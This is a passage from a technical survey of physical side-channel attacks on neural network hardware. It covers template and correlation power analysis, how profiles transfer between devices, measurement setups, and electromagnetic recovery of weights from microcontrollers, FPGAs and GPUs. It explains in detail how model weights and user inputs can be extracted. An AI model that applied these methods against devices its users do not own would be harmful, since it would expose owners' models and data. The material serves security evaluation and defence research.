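Constant-time code can make a power attack easier. When Batina and colleagues attacked multiplications on the ATmega328P, the correlations were fairly low, partly because their timing varied, which spread the useful signal over several clock cycles. A constant-time multiplication puts that signal at the same point in every trace.

Maji and colleagues tested their own constant-time code against power analysis and found that it leaked. On the ATmega328P, correlation analysis of the multiplication revealed both the sign and the size of a weight. Their constant-time ReLU did worse. It turns the sign of the input into a byte of all 0s or all 1s, then uses this byte to keep the input or set it to zero. (Programmers call such a byte a mask, but it is unrelated to masking by random shares.) The byte's Hamming weight is 0 for a negative input and 8 for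 a positive one, about the largest difference a byte can produce, and a t-test distinguished the two after about 25 measurements. Tyvodar and colleagues use the same kind of selection, with 32 bits, in their sigmoid and other curved functions to mark whether an input lies outside the formula's range. Their code may well leak through power even if it withstands a timing attacker. They did not study power leakage in the same depth, and they tested single functions, not a complete network.

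In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their power countermeasure might have created a timing difference. They built an FPGA accelerator that classifies 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and protected it first with masking and then with shuffling. They argue that it resists timing attacks because it runs in constant time and never accesses off-chip memory. To shuffle a layer, the hardware starts at a random neuron and goes through the rest in order. This is simple with 1,024 neurons, since ten random bits make every starting point equally likely.

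Dubey and colleagues left out another possible shuffle, starting each weighted sum at a random pixel, because an unbiased version would need a variable-time generator. There are 784 pixels, which is not a power of two, and ten random bits give 1,024 possible numbers, 240 too many. If the hardware wraps the extra numbers around to the beginning, the first 240 pixels become twice as likely as the others. If it discards them and draws again, every pixel is equally likely but the running time varies. One draw is enough 77% of the time, two are needed 18% of the time, and the rest take longer.

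They may have been more cautious than necessary. The number of draws depends on the discarded random numbers, not on the weights, the image or the starting pixel finally chosen. As long as the generator is unpredictable, an attacker learns nothing secret from the extra time. But with redraws, the design would not have run in a fixed number of cycles, and an evaluator would have had to show that the variation was harmless.

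The variation would also have complicated the power tests, which usually compare traces point by point and so rely on each operation happening at the same moment in every trace. If a countermeasure changes the running time, the traces no longer line up and the leakage looks smaller, though an attacker may be able to realign them. A power evaluation should therefore report running times with the countermeasure on and off, and separately for each class of input. If the times vary only with the device's random numbers, readers need to know whether the evaluator realigned the traces before testing. If they vary with the weights or the user's data, the countermeasure has created a new side channel. Random skipping needs the same check, since the weakness that Casalino and colleagues found in MACPruning came from its control flow.

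## Profiled and unprofiled attackers

The attacker who defeated the random delays on the Cortex-M4 had profiled the delayed functions in advance, timing each one 10,000 times. Without profiling, the attacker would have had to guess how long a delayed sigmoid takes on average. Researchers who measure power or electromagnetic emission also have to decide whether to allow profiling, and their decision affects how strong the attack is and what they can conclude if it fails.

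A profiled attacker first learns how a similar device under their control leaks, then applies that knowledge to the target. An unprofiled attacker has only the target's traces and an assumed leakage model. Standaert (2016), in *Towards Fair and Efficient Evaluations of Leaking Cryptographic Devices*, distinguishes the two by their control over the secret. The profiled attacker has a device on which they control everything, including the key and possibly the random numbers, while the unprofiled attacker can access only the device that holds the unknown key. For a neural network, the secret is the weights or the user's input, depending on which the attacker wants to recover.

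| | Profiled | Unprofiled |
|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | A similar device, and traces from it for which the attacker knows the secret | Nothing |
| Assumed about leakage | The target leaks in the same way as the practice device | A general rule, such as the Hamming weight, fits the target |
| Possible reasons for failure | The defence works, the attacker took too few traces, the profile is poor, or it does not carry over to the target | The defence works, the attacker took too few traces, or the rule is wrong |

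If a profiled attack fails, the evaluator can check the profile by attacking the practice device with fresh traces. If the attack works there but not on the target, it probably failed because the devices differ, so the failure is weak evidence that the countermeasure works. An unprofiled attacker has no practice device on which to check the assumed leakage model.

### Why an unprofiled attacker needs a leakage model

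Suppose a device multiplies the inputs 1, 2 and 3 by a secret weight that is either 5 or 7. The products are 5, 10 and 15 if the weight is 5, and 7, 14 and 21 if it is 7. An attacker who assumes nothing about leakage can only group the traces by predicted product and check whether the groups differ. Both guesses give the same three groups, one for each input, so the attacker can't tell which is right. An attacker who assumes that leakage depends on the Hamming weight, the number of 1s in the product's binary form, can distinguish them. The products 5, 10 and 15 contain two, two and four 1s, while 7, 14 and 21 contain three each. If the traces for input 3 stand out from the rest, the secret weight is probably 5.

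No differential power analysis (DPA) method can recover the secret without prior knowledge of the leakage if the targeted function is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different results. Whitnall, Oswald and Standaert (2014) showed this in *The myth of generic DPA. . . and the magic of learning*, and Wang, Yu and colleagues (2016) restate it in *Evaluation and Improvement of Generic-Emulating DPA Attacks*. Multiplication by a fixed nonzero weight is injective, apart from rounding. Whitnall and colleagues also found that a slight assumption, not specific to any device, is enough to attack many targets. Standaert nevertheless concludes that some devices leak in ways that only a profiled attack can evaluate soundly.

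### Learning a template

*Template Attacks* (Chari, Rao and Rohatgi, 2002) introduced the classic profiled method. The attacker chooses the values to distinguish and records many traces of each, typically a thousand, on the practice device. The attacker then averages the traces for each value, keeps only the points in time where the means differ clearly, and measures the noise around each mean. Each value's template consists of its mean and a description of the noise.

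A template describes noise with a covariance matrix, which records how much the noise varies at each point in the trace and how closely the noise at different points varies together. Earlier methods averaged noise away, whereas a template uses it. Suppose that the first point averages 10 for value A and 12 for value B, while a second point averages 10 for both. A new trace reads 13 at both points. The first point alone suggests B. But if noise usually raises both points together, the second reading shows that noise added about 3 this time, which suggests A. With a standard deviation of 2 at each point and a correlation of 0.9, A is about six times as likely as B. An attacker who ignored the correlation would judge B 2.7 times as likely as A.

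If the noise follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ for every value, the score of value c for a trace t is

−½ (t − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t − μ_c)

where t lists the readings at the chosen points and μ_c lists the mean readings for c. Scores closer to zero are better. To combine several traces, the attacker adds up the scores that each candidate secret earns and picks the candidate with the highest total.

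Chari and colleagues developed template attacks for cases in which the attacker gets only one trace, such as the start-up of the RC4 cipher. When they treated 42 points of that trace as independent, they identified four similar key bytes correctly only 65% to 86% of the time. When they also used the covariances, they could break the cipher from a single trace. They call templates the "strongest form of side channel attack possible" in an information-theoretic sense, but this holds only if the attacker describes the signal and noise accurately, and the Gaussian distribution is an approximation. Standaert adds that an attacker who overlooks the informative points in a trace cannot make up for it with better statistics.

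### What people confuse with profiling

Knowing the architecture is a separate advantage from having a practice device. The CSI NN attack on weights depends on knowing the architecture but uses no practice device. ScaAR, the attack that classifies a user's images, uses a practice device, although its attacker knows nothing about the software's design.

Whether an attacker can choose the target's inputs is also separate from whether the attacker has a profile. Profiled attackers normally choose the inputs to their own device, but this gives them no control over the target. The ScaAR attacker doesn't even know the victim's input. Narkthong and Xu's attacker has no profile but chooses every input to the target.

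Deep learning causes the most confusion because both profiled and unprofiled attackers use it. Profiled attackers often train a neural network on labelled traces instead of building templates, so they don't have to assume Gaussian noise or select points by hand. *SoK: Deep Learning-based Physical Side-channel Analysis* (Picek, Perin and colleagues, 2023) describes an unprofiled method by Timon that needs only the target's traces. For each guess at the secret, the attacker computes the values the device would have processed, labels the traces accordingly and trains a network to predict the labels. The network learns the labels from the right guess because they match something real in the traces, while labels from a wrong guess are close to random.

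*A Comprehensive Survey on the Non-Invasive Passive Side-Channel Analysis* (Socha, Miškovský and Novotný, 2022) notes that the unprofiled version has the same problem with injective functions, so it still needs a leakage model. It is also slow, because attacking one byte of an AES key usually means training 256 networks. Attacking one weight at the resolution Fillo and colleagues used for the first stage of their search would mean training 40,001 networks.

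A profiled attack that uses deep learning can also fail because of problems with the network. *Strive to Fail*, a thesis on deep learning in side-channel evaluation, lists sensitivity to settings, unstable training and overfitting among the drawbacks. An overfitted network has learned peculiarities of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. If a single badly tuned network fails to break a countermeasure, that is very weak evidence that the countermeasure works.

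### Guess My Weight

In *Guess My Weight* (October 2026), Fillo and colleagues applied a template attack to the weights of a small neural network, with layers of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, running without countermeasures on an ARM Cortex-M4. They believe theirs is the first template attack to recover a 32-bit floating-point weight exactly. However, Sanjaya and colleagues describe an earlier template attack that recovered accelerator weights in an evaluation framework written in SystemC, a language for modelling hardware.

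For the profile, the team recorded 50,000 power traces, giving the network new random weights after every 100 traces, for 500 configurations in all. They knew the first weight and the first input each time, so they could compute the product and label the trace with the product's Hamming weight. The other weights changed too, and the team treated their effects as noise. This kept the templates from depending on one network. A profile built on a single set of weights could have picked up signals from the other multiplications that would be absent from the target.

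A 32-bit product can contain anywhere from 0 to 32 ones, so there were 33 classes. Very low and very high counts are rare, and only 16 classes had the 30 traces the team required to estimate a mean. For the other 17, they fitted a straight line to the 16 estimated means and extended it. Each template used five points of the trace. At the first point, the noise was two to three times as large as the difference between neighbouring classes, so a single trace gave little information about the class.

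For the attack, they loaded a fixed network and recorded 5,000 traces with random known inputs. Testing every possible 32-bit weight would have taken too long, so they searched in three stages. The coarse stage ignored the last 15 bits of each product, which made it tolerant of small errors in a guess. It kept the six best candidates: one close to the true weight of 1.43, one close to −1.43, and four close to a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of the true weight. The second stage refined each of the six using more bits. The final stage compared 22,550 exact values, including the neighbours of the best candidate and versions of it with the opposite sign or a different scale.

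The team ran the whole attack 100 times on random selections from the 5,000 traces and counted only a match in all 32 bits as a success:

| Traces from the target | Exact recoveries |
|---|---|
| 38 | about 64% |
| 73 | 88% |
| 138 | 95% |
| 171 | 99% |
| 263 or more (up to 500) | 100% |

The 100 runs shared one weight, one profile and one pool of traces, so they were far from independent. When the team used the traces in recorded order, as a real attacker would, the attack kept returning 1/256 of the true weight until it had 446 traces. Random selections mix measurements from the whole session, which may average out slow changes in the equipment.

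The experiment covers only the first weight in the first layer, where the attacker chooses the input that the weight is multiplied by and doesn't need to know any earlier weights. The team also built the profile and ran the attack on the same physical board, reprogramming it in between. They leave other boards, other sessions and deeper layers to future work.

The processor has hardware for floating-point arithmetic, but the team kept a default compiler setting that makes the program do it in software. Each multiplication therefore took many integer instructions, and the product affected the power draw at several moments. A program that uses the hardware unit could leak quite differently, so a profile of one version may be useless against the other.

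The experiment doesn't show how much the profile helped, either, because Fillo and colleagues did not run correlation power analysis (CPA), the standard unprofiled method, on the same traces. At the five chosen points, the correlation between the power draw and the Hamming weight of the product had an absolute value between 0.74 and 0.93, so an unprofiled attacker who assumed Hamming-weight leakage would also have had a strong signal. The templates were also based on Hamming-weight classes of the products, so the profile refined the usual leakage model without replacing it.

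### Moving the profile to another device

Manufacturing variation makes two chips of the same model differ slightly. In *Mind the Portability*, Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2020) measured how much this matters to a profiled attacker. They built four copies of a board with the ATmega328P, one of the microcontrollers from CSI NN, and ran AES on them without countermeasures. They recorded 50,000 power traces for each combination of board and key studied, trained several kinds of classifier, and counted how many traces from the target each one needed to rank the correct key byte first. The table gives the results for the two best classifiers, both neural networks that used the whole trace.

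| Practice device and target | Traces needed from the target |
|---|---|
| Same board, same key | up to 3 |
| Same board, different key | 3 |
| Different board, same key | 7 or more |
| Different board, different key | somewhat more than 60 |

A test on one board and one key would therefore have overstated the attack about twentyfold. Simpler classifiers that used only 50 points did worse. In the hardest case, none of them ranked the correct value in the top 15 of 256 after 100 traces. The networks had overfitted to the practice board. Longer training kept improving their accuracy on that board but barely changed it on another.

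Bhasin and colleagues conclude that changing the board and the key together is much worse than the sum of the two separate effects. But they measured the effect of changing only the board on one pair of boards, and the combined effect on four pairs, three of which included a board that was not in the first comparison. If that board were unusual, it would account for part of the increase from 7 traces to 60.

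Other experiments also found that profiled attacks work less well on a device other than the one used for practice. Bhasin and colleagues cite a template attack on a wireless keyboard whose success rate fell from 100% on the practice keyboard to 28% on another. In a 2018 contest, the winning attack on a protected version of AES needed one trace from the practice device, but five traces and 44 hours of computing for a different one. *Template Attacks on Different Devices* (Choudary and Kuhn, 2014) had already tested templates on four devices and tried several ways to make them transfer better.

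The measuring equipment causes the same problem. Bhasin and colleagues placed an electromagnetic probe over one Arduino board three times, aiming for the same position each time. A network trained on 40,000 traces from one placement usually failed to find the correct key within 20 traces from another. With only 10,000 training traces, most attempts succeeded, probably because the network had less chance to learn the probe's exact position.

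Training on a second board can recover part of the loss. When the researchers trained a network on equal numbers of traces from two boards and attacked a third, the number of traces needed fell from over 20 to two in the best case. The gain was large in two of their three combinations and small in the other. An attacker who can buy one practice board for a few dollars can usually buy two, so a result from a single board may be close to what a careful attacker could achieve. Picek, Perin and colleagues accordingly treat results from a single device as an upper limit on the attacker's power.

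*Guess My Weight* falls under "same board, different key", because its profile covered 500 random weights and the target weight was a different one. That was an easy case for the best AES classifiers. The attack would probably need more than 171 traces on a second board, but nobody can say how many more. The twentyfold figure comes from neural networks attacking a cipher, and five-point templates might carry over better or worse. The ATmega328P is also an easy test, because its large, 350-nanometre transistors vary little from chip to chip. Bhasin and colleagues chose it for that reason, and they expect newer chips to vary more.

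### When a similar device is available

A hobbyist can order the development boards used in these experiments online and load any program onto them. If a product contains the same microcontroller and runs a network from a public software library, an attacker can build a close copy of it. The attacker still has to match the compiler settings, the clock speed and the power supply, and *Guess My Weight* did not test how much a mismatch affects the attack.

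It is harder to get a programmable copy of a locked vendor chip. The manufacturer may encrypt the program, disable the programming port and sell the chip only to large customers. An attacker can buy ten units of the finished product, but all ten hold the same unknown weights. Without knowing the weights, the attacker can't label the traces and so can't build the kind of profile that Fillo and colleagues used.

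The lock protects the user's data much less. An attacker who wants to recognize other people's images can buy the product, show it pictures of their own and label each trace with the matching picture, all without knowing the weights. Both ScaAR and the membership inference attack by Sanjaya and Mishra are profiled attacks of this kind. A manufacturer who relies on locked chips should therefore assume a profiled attacker for the inputs and at most an unprofiled one for the weights.

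An attacker without an exact copy of the target may profile a similar device instead. Picek, Perin and colleagues report a classification by Zhang and colleagues that separates identical devices from two other kinds. "Homogeneous" devices have different chips from the same manufacturer, and "heterogeneous" devices have chips from different manufacturers. Bhasin's four boards were identical in this sense, and even they caused a large loss. Results from them provide little evidence about an attacker who profiles a different chip.

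The evaluator can have more access than any of these attackers. A laboratory that works with the manufacturer can get unlocked samples with known weights and, for a masked implementation, often the random numbers too. Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, point out that protected software can output its random numbers during the evaluation with little effect on the rest of its leakage, and that the manufacturer can remove this function before sale. The evaluator can then learn how each share leaks on its own, which is very hard without the random numbers.

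### The case for the worst case

Evaluators who use all this access argue that they cannot foresee who will attack a product over its lifetime. UCL Crypto Group's *Evaluation of Side-Channel Attacks* (2012) points out that an evaluator's chosen attack may be weaker than one that appears later, which would invalidate the verdict. A good template attack leaves a margin for such improvements. Chip locks can also fail, giving the attacker access closer to the evaluator's.

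Profiling matters most when there is a countermeasure to test. According to Standaert, several published methods are equally efficient against unprotected ciphers, but against masking or shuffling, only the maximum-likelihood approach used in template attacks is guaranteed to make the best use of the traces. A small difference between profiled and unprofiled attacks on an unprotected device may therefore not hold once the countermeasure is on.

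Azouaoui and colleagues describe an AES implementation for the Cortex-M4, published by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, that combined masking with shuffling. Preliminary tests found no dependence on the data in up to 100,000 traces. Bronchain and Standaert then attacked each layer of protection separately, using the source code and a profile built with knowledge of the random numbers. With fewer than 2,000 traces, they narrowed the key down to about four billion candidates, which an ordinary computer can search.

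Profiling explains only part of this gap. Bronchain and Standaert also combined many points and intermediate values, and Azouaoui and colleagues think that knowing the code and the random numbers was critical. Without the code, an attacker would have struggled to separate the layers. Not knowing the code mattered much less for an unprotected elliptic-curve implementation that Azouaoui and colleagues also discuss, because an attacker could guess much of its structure.

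### The case for limiting the attacker

*Profiled Side-channel Analysis in the Efficient Attacker Framework* (Picek, Heuser and colleagues, 2021) argues that an attacker with no limits is unrealistic and a poor basis for comparisons. In theory, such an attacker always finds the best attack, and the designer can do nothing about it. But taking traces and tuning classifiers takes time, and at some point the effort exceeds the value of the secret. A small company that assumes an unlimited attacker could use up battery life and chip area to protect a cheap sensor from an attack that nobody would bother to carry out.

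They propose asking how little profiling an attacker can get away with. The evaluator fixes the number of traces Q from the target, a measure of success and a limit H on how many classifier designs the attacker may try. The result is the smallest number of profiling traces N for which the attack still succeeds:

min { N : average rank of the true key byte < 20, given Q and at most H designs }

The threshold of 20 is an example, low enough for a computer to search through the remaining keys. Evaluators do better under the rule when they find an attack that achieves more with fewer resources, so the rule does not make the attacker weaker.

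Picek and colleagues tried this on public traces of masked AES. In one experiment with 40,000 profiling traces, the best of five randomly chosen network designs needed about 3,100 traces from the target, while the best of 50 needed about 1,000. On a related set of traces, a network that other researchers had carefully tuned needed only one trace to reach the threshold, and it did best with 30,000 profiling traces. More profiling sometimes made the attack worse, as it had with the badly placed probe. The number of designs an evaluator tries can matter more than the number of traces they collect.

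The minimum amount of profiling needed for a successful attack, N, depends on which attacks the evaluator considered. An attacker with that much profiling can succeed, but a better classifier could later succeed with less. The designers of a product that must stay secure for ten years therefore need to allow for attacks that require less profiling than N.

Certification schemes already include profiling when they score the difficulty of an attack. The smart-card guidance for Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, gives harder attacks higher scores. According to Picek and colleagues, profiling adds nothing to the score if it takes under an hour, 1 point if under a day, 2 if under a week, 3 if under a month and 5 if longer. The guidance also counts access to "open samples", on which the attacker knows or can choose the secret.

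Azouaoui and colleagues suggest a procedure that suits both camps. The evaluator starts with the worst case, then removes one advantage at a time, such as access to the random numbers, the source code or a practice device, and records how much harder the attack becomes. For a neural network on a locked chip, the manufacturer could then see how much of the protection comes from the countermeasure and how much comes from the lock, which stops attackers from loading their own weights.

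### Why trace counts from the two settings don't compare

*Guess My Weight* used 50,000 traces to build its profile and then needed 171 more for a success rate of 99%. Casalino and colleagues used 50,000 in each of their unprofiled experiments on random skipping. That is almost 300 times as many as the profiled attack needed after profiling, but the totals are nearly the same. Neither comparison is fair, because only one of the targets was defended, and 50,000 is the number of traces Casalino and colleagues collected, not the smallest number that would have worked.

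Even on the same device, trace counts for profiled and unprofiled attacks aren't directly comparable, because the unprofiled count includes every measurement the attacker makes and the profiled count includes only those taken from the target. An attacker can often lower the profiled count by collecting more profiling traces or tuning the classifier better. Picek and colleagues complain that researchers usually fix the size of the profile arbitrarily, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about the attack or the defence. Fillo and colleagues, for example, report results only for a profile of 50,000 traces, so it is unclear how many target traces the attack would need with a profile of 5,000.

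The relevant trace count depends on the attacker's situation. For someone with a few minutes beside a stranger's device, the number of traces from the target matters, since they can spend months building a profile on their own device and reuse it on the next victim. For someone who wants the weights of a product they own, the total number of traces matters, including those used for profiling. If every unit holds the same weights, this attacker has to succeed only once, and a profile saves work only if they can reuse it on other products with the same chip, or if the countermeasure defeats every leakage model they could have assumed without a profile.

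## How measurements are taken

The number of traces an attack needs depends on how well the evaluator records them. A noisy probe, a badly chosen recording window or a slow oscilloscope can hide a leak, while a quiet laboratory board can make a leak look easier to exploit than it would be in a finished product.

### From the chip to the recording

The target is usually a development board that gives researchers easy access to the chip's supply line. ChipWhisperer, a family of low-cost instruments for side-channel research, combines such a target with the recording hardware. Fillo et al. and Casalino et al. both used a ChipWhisperer-Lite with a Cortex-M4. The experiments in *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025), which proposes a protected way to shuffle multiplications, used the same setup. In *Beyond TVLA* (2026), Mikulec, Breier and Hou tested this method on the newer ChipWhisperer-Husky with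 a SAM4S chip, which also contains a Cortex-M4.

Much of the evidence on microcontrollers comes from one processor design running at about 7.37 MHz. The chip on the ChipWhisperer-Lite board can run at 72 MHz, but the slower clock helps the evaluator because the signal from one instruction has more time to die away before the next begins.

To measure power, the evaluator puts a small resistor, called a shunt, in the supply line and records the voltage across it, which equals the current times the resistance. A larger shunt gives a larger signal, but it also makes the chip's supply voltage less steady. Dubey and colleagues used a 1-ohm shunt on a SAKURA-G, an FPGA board for side-channel research. The same group had tested an earlier accelerator on a SAKURA-X board with a 0.01-ohm shunt, and added a low-noise amplifier to the ones already on that board. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun found a change of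 40 microamperes for a single bit, which would produce 40 microvolts across the 1-ohm shunt but only 0.4 microvolts across the 0.01-ohm shunt.

The amplifier's gain has to suit the signal, because too little or too much can hide a leak. If the gain is too low, small differences disappear when the recorder rounds each voltage to a whole number. If it is too high, the peaks exceed the recorder's range and are all recorded as the same maximum value. Fillo and colleagues used a gain of 25 decibels, which makes the voltage about 18 times larger.

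A ChipWhisperer usually supplies the target's clock and takes exactly four samples per cycle, so each sample falls at the same point of the cycle in every trace. An attacker who records a product running on its own clock lacks this synchronization and normally needs a higher sampling rate to compensate.

The sampling rate also matters for masking because of glitches, which are brief, unintended changes in a circuit's output when its inputs arrive at slightly different times. A glitch can combine two shares for a fraction of a clock cycle. To see these effects better, Dubey and colleagues slowed the FPGA from 24 to 1.5 MHz for some tests and sampled four times as fast, which raised the number of samples per cycle from about five to 333.

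| Study | Recorder and target | Clock | Samples per second | Samples per cycle | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fillo and colleagues | ChipWhisperer-Lite, Cortex-M4 | 7.37 MHz | 29.5 million | 4 | 50,000 for the profile, 5,000 for the attack |
| Casalino and colleagues | ChipWhisperer-Lite, Cortex-M4 | 7.37 MHz | 29.5 million | 4 | Five sets of 50,000 |
| Mikulec and colleagues | ChipWhisperer-Husky, SAM4S | 7.36 MHz | 14.7 million stored | 2 | 25,000 in each of two groups |
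| Dubey and colleagues, whole inference | PicoScope, SAKURA-G | 24 MHz | 125 million | 5 | 2 million |
| Dubey and colleagues, isolated gate | PicoScope, SAKURA-G | 1.5 MHz | 500 million | 333 | 500,000 |
| Earlier accelerator from the same group | PicoScope, SAKURA-X | 24 MHz | 250 million | 10 | 100,000 |

### Trigger, window and order

A trigger is the signal that starts the recording. Fillo and colleagues wrote their firmware to raise a pin just before the inference and lower it afterwards, so the first multiplication appeared at the same place in every trace. Evaluators can do this because they control the firmware. An attacker with a purchased product has to find the starting point another way, for example by watching for the message that delivers the input or by searching the recording for a recognisable pattern.

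Lacking a trigger would hinder an attacker more on some targets than on others. Casalino and colleagues found individual multiplications by pattern matching even though the countermeasure kept moving them, but they knew the code and had a board with little noise. Assuming a trigger, like making other generous assumptions about the attacker, is more appropriate for testing a countermeasure than for claiming that an attack is practical.

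The recording must cover the moment when the secret leaks, which may come later than expected. On the unprotected network, Casalino and colleagues found that some weights leaked during their own multiplication, some during the next one, and some during both. One weight stood out only during the next multiplication, so it would have looked safe in a recording that stopped after its own. The team suspects the cause is how the Cortex-M4 carries out its multiply-and-add instruction.

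Mikulec and colleagues recorded the whole computation of one neuron, about 54,000 clock cycles. Their new statistical test singled out two points, and one came fewer than 100 cycles before the end, so a recording that stopped slightly earlier would have missed it.

The recorder's memory also limits the length of a recording. Fillo and colleagues recorded 24,400 samples per inference, close to the ChipWhisperer-Lite's limit, and analysed the first 1,000. Their network has only 67 multiplications. In *Make Shuffling Great Again*, a network of the same shape on the same chip took about 136 clock cycles per multiplication. At that speed, the multiplications alone would fill more than 36,000 samples, so even this small network probably doesn't fit into one recording.

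The order of acquisition matters when an evaluator compares two groups of traces, because temperature, supply voltage and the equipment itself change slowly during a session. Take two groups of 25,000 traces and a t-test that counts any value above 4.5 as a leak, the usual threshold. Suppose the readings drift upward over the session by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. If the evaluator records one group first and then the other, their averages differ by half the drift, and the t statistic is about

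0.05 / √(2/25,000) ≈ 5.6

If the two groups were measured one after the other, drift would make even a device with no leak fail the test. Mikulec and colleagues therefore alternated between the groups, so that drift affected both equally.

When fixed and random inputs strictly alternate, every trace in one group follows a trace from the other, so values left in the chip by the previous inference can differ systematically between the groups. Dubey and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing fixed and random images in random order.

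Drift also affects attacks. To let the board settle, Fillo and colleagues ran 50 inferences before recording, but their attack still did worse on traces in their recorded order than on randomly selected traces.

### The cost of a long inference

Dubey and colleagues' accelerator saves chip area by doing all its additions with a single adder, which makes it slow. One inference takes about 3 million clock cycles, or 122 milliseconds at 24 MHz. At 125 million samples per second, each trace has about 15 million samples. Two million traces took up 28 terabytes.

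Recording the traces took a week, or about 0.3 seconds per trace, so the accelerator was computing less than half the time. Calculating the t statistics for a single plot then took three days on a high-end PC. Dubey and colleagues point out that 100 million traces, a number researchers have used to evaluate AES, would take roughly a year.

These figures are for the coarser of the two settings. At 1.5 MHz and 500 million samples per second, one inference would last almost two seconds and produce about 980 million samples. Two million traces would require 45 days of computation and, at one byte per sample, about two petabytes of storage.

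The team looked for second-order leakage in the complete design, meaning leakage that shows up only in the spread of the readings or in combinations of points. Masking with two shares normally leaves some. They found none in a million traces and stopped there because continuing would have taken too long. This is weak evidence that the design has no second-order leakage, since more traces might well have revealed it.

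### Testing only part of the network

Dubey and colleagues then tested one of the design's main building blocks, a masked AND gate, in isolation. The gate needs only four clock cycles, which made the slow clock and the high sampling rate practical. The signal from a single gate was too weak to detect even with 10 million traces, so they put 32 copies on the FPGA, all with the same inputs. With 500,000 traces, they saw clear second-order leakage and no first-order leakage (leakage in the average reading).

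The second-order result showed that the equipment could detect a leak, which makes the first-order result more credible. The trace count doesn't apply to the accelerator, because the 32 copies strengthen the signal and the rest of the accelerator adds noise that the isolated gate doesn't have. Testing the gate alone also can't reveal problems in how the gates are connected, such as a register that receives one share of a value immediately after the other.

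For two later versions of the accelerator, the team recorded short windows of the real computation, one covering the transition from the input layer to the first hidden layer and the other covering the whole output layer. In support, they cite a precedent from cryptography, where evaluators of the RSA cipher analyse only the first few of many similar operations. The argument is fairly strong for this accelerator because every layer uses the same adder. It would be weaker for software that uses different routines for different layers. The windows leave out the later hidden layers and the transitions between them.

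Mikulec and colleagues trained a network with layers of 300, 100 and 10 neurons to read handwritten digits, but the firmware they measured computes only the first neuron, which has 784 of the network's roughly 266,000 weights (0.3%). This is enough for the study's purpose of comparing two statistical tests. The measurements don't cover the other neurons, the transitions between layers or the choice of the final label. Sanjaya and Mishra found that this last step gave the strongest signal about whether an input was in the training data.

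Evaluators who test only part of a network often choose the first layer, which is the easiest to attack because they control its inputs exactly and need no weights from other layers. A failure there is conclusive, but a countermeasure that passes may still have a flaw in code that only the later layers use.

Researchers sometimes evaluate a hardware countermeasure on a chip that lacks the hardware. *BlackJack* (2023) proposes a unit that shuffles a network's operations, but the test chip, a Cortex-M0+, had no such unit. The researchers calculated a shuffled order in advance and loaded it before each run. The traces show how shuffling affects an attack on the weights, but they contain no emissions from the circuit that would generate the order, so they can't show whether that circuit leaks it.

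### Power and near-field electromagnetic measurement

An electromagnetic probe held within a few millimetres of the chip needs no shunt in the supply line, but its signal tends to be noisier than a power measurement. *BlackJack* recovered every weight of a small network from 100 power traces, whereas the electromagnetic attack in *CSI NN* needed several hundred traces and was less exact. *BlackJack* attributes the difference partly to noise in the electromagnetic signal and partly to its own target's simpler number format. The chips and networks also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the choice of side channel.

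In the same paper, they call electromagnetic emission "merely a proxy for power". The emission does come from the current the chip draws, but a shunt measures that current for the whole chip, while a small probe responds mostly to the circuits beneath it. Dubey and colleagues cite earlier work in which a circuit that kept its total power nearly constant still leaked to a probe placed over part of it. A designer who relies on balancing power therefore also needs a local electromagnetic test, because a defence could pass a power test and still fail against a probe.

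The result can depend on where the probe is placed. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) measured a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor (GPU). They photographed the chip in infrared light, which passes through silicon, to find the blocks that do the arithmetic. They then used t-tests to find the positions that leaked most. All the active blocks leaked, but some revealed only some of the weights. An evaluator who tried only one position could have wrongly concluded that the other weights were safe.

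This measurement required much more expensive equipment than a ChipWhisperer. The processor ran at 920 MHz, and the oscilloscope took 20 billion samples per second, about 22 per cycle. Averaging the signal over three to five cycles made the leakage clearer, probably because the GPU doesn't always perform the same calculation in the same cycle. The team recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network. The paper gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of traces needed, while an earlier attack on a GPU needed millions. For one weight, combining three values that depended on it reduced the number to about 10,000. The attacker had to choose the inputs, setting three of every four to zero, so that each result depended on a single weight.

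### Measuring from a distance

Horvath and colleagues also used an antenna to measure an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, while it ran the language model Llama 3.2 1B. They placed the antenna 25 centimetres from the chip, and then 100 centimetres away with a pane of glass in between. The number of tokens the model generated was clearly visible in the signal.

A software-defined radio, which tunes to one frequency and keeps only a narrow band around it, recorded the signal. The card's clock acts like a carrier wave, and the data slightly change its strength. The radio took only 4 million samples per second while the processor ran at 2,565 million cycles per second, so each sample covers about 640 cycles. A sampling rate far below the clock rate can still capture leakage, although each sample mixes the effects of many operations.

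Choosing which frequency to measure was difficult. With a larger workload, the monitoring software reported that the clock had risen to 2,865 MHz, but the team found a negligible signal there and clear leakage at the old frequency of 2,565 MHz. Someone who tuned only to the reported frequency would have wrongly concluded that the card did not leak.

To test how well the distant signal could reveal weights, Horvath and colleagues attacked one weight in each of three matrices. They assumed the attacker already knew the seven weights before it, which left 5,106 candidates. From 100 centimetres, through the glass, they recorded 2 million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs. The correct weight ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. At 25 centimetres without glass, they got better results with half as many traces. Since the distance and the glass changed together,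 the experiment can't separate their effects.

The team describes this as a proof of concept that is not yet practical. An attacker would have to repeat the work for every weight, and can't freely choose the numbers that enter a language model's first layer, because the model looks them up in a fixed table. The card also draws far more power than a microcontroller, so the result is weak evidence of how far away someone could measure a small sensor.

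They call this far-field measurement, meaning that the antenna is far enough away for the emission to behave as a radio wave. The usual estimate for where the far field begins is

R = 2D²/λ

where D is the size of the radiating object and λ the wavelength. With the chip's size of 2.5 centimetres and a wavelength of about 12 centimetres, R is about one centimetre. The researchers acknowledge that something other than the chip may be radiating. If it were a conductor 25 centimetres long on the circuit board, the far field would begin just over a metre away, and neither antenna position would qualify. The measured leakage would be just as real, but nobody could use the far-field label to predict how it weakens with distance.

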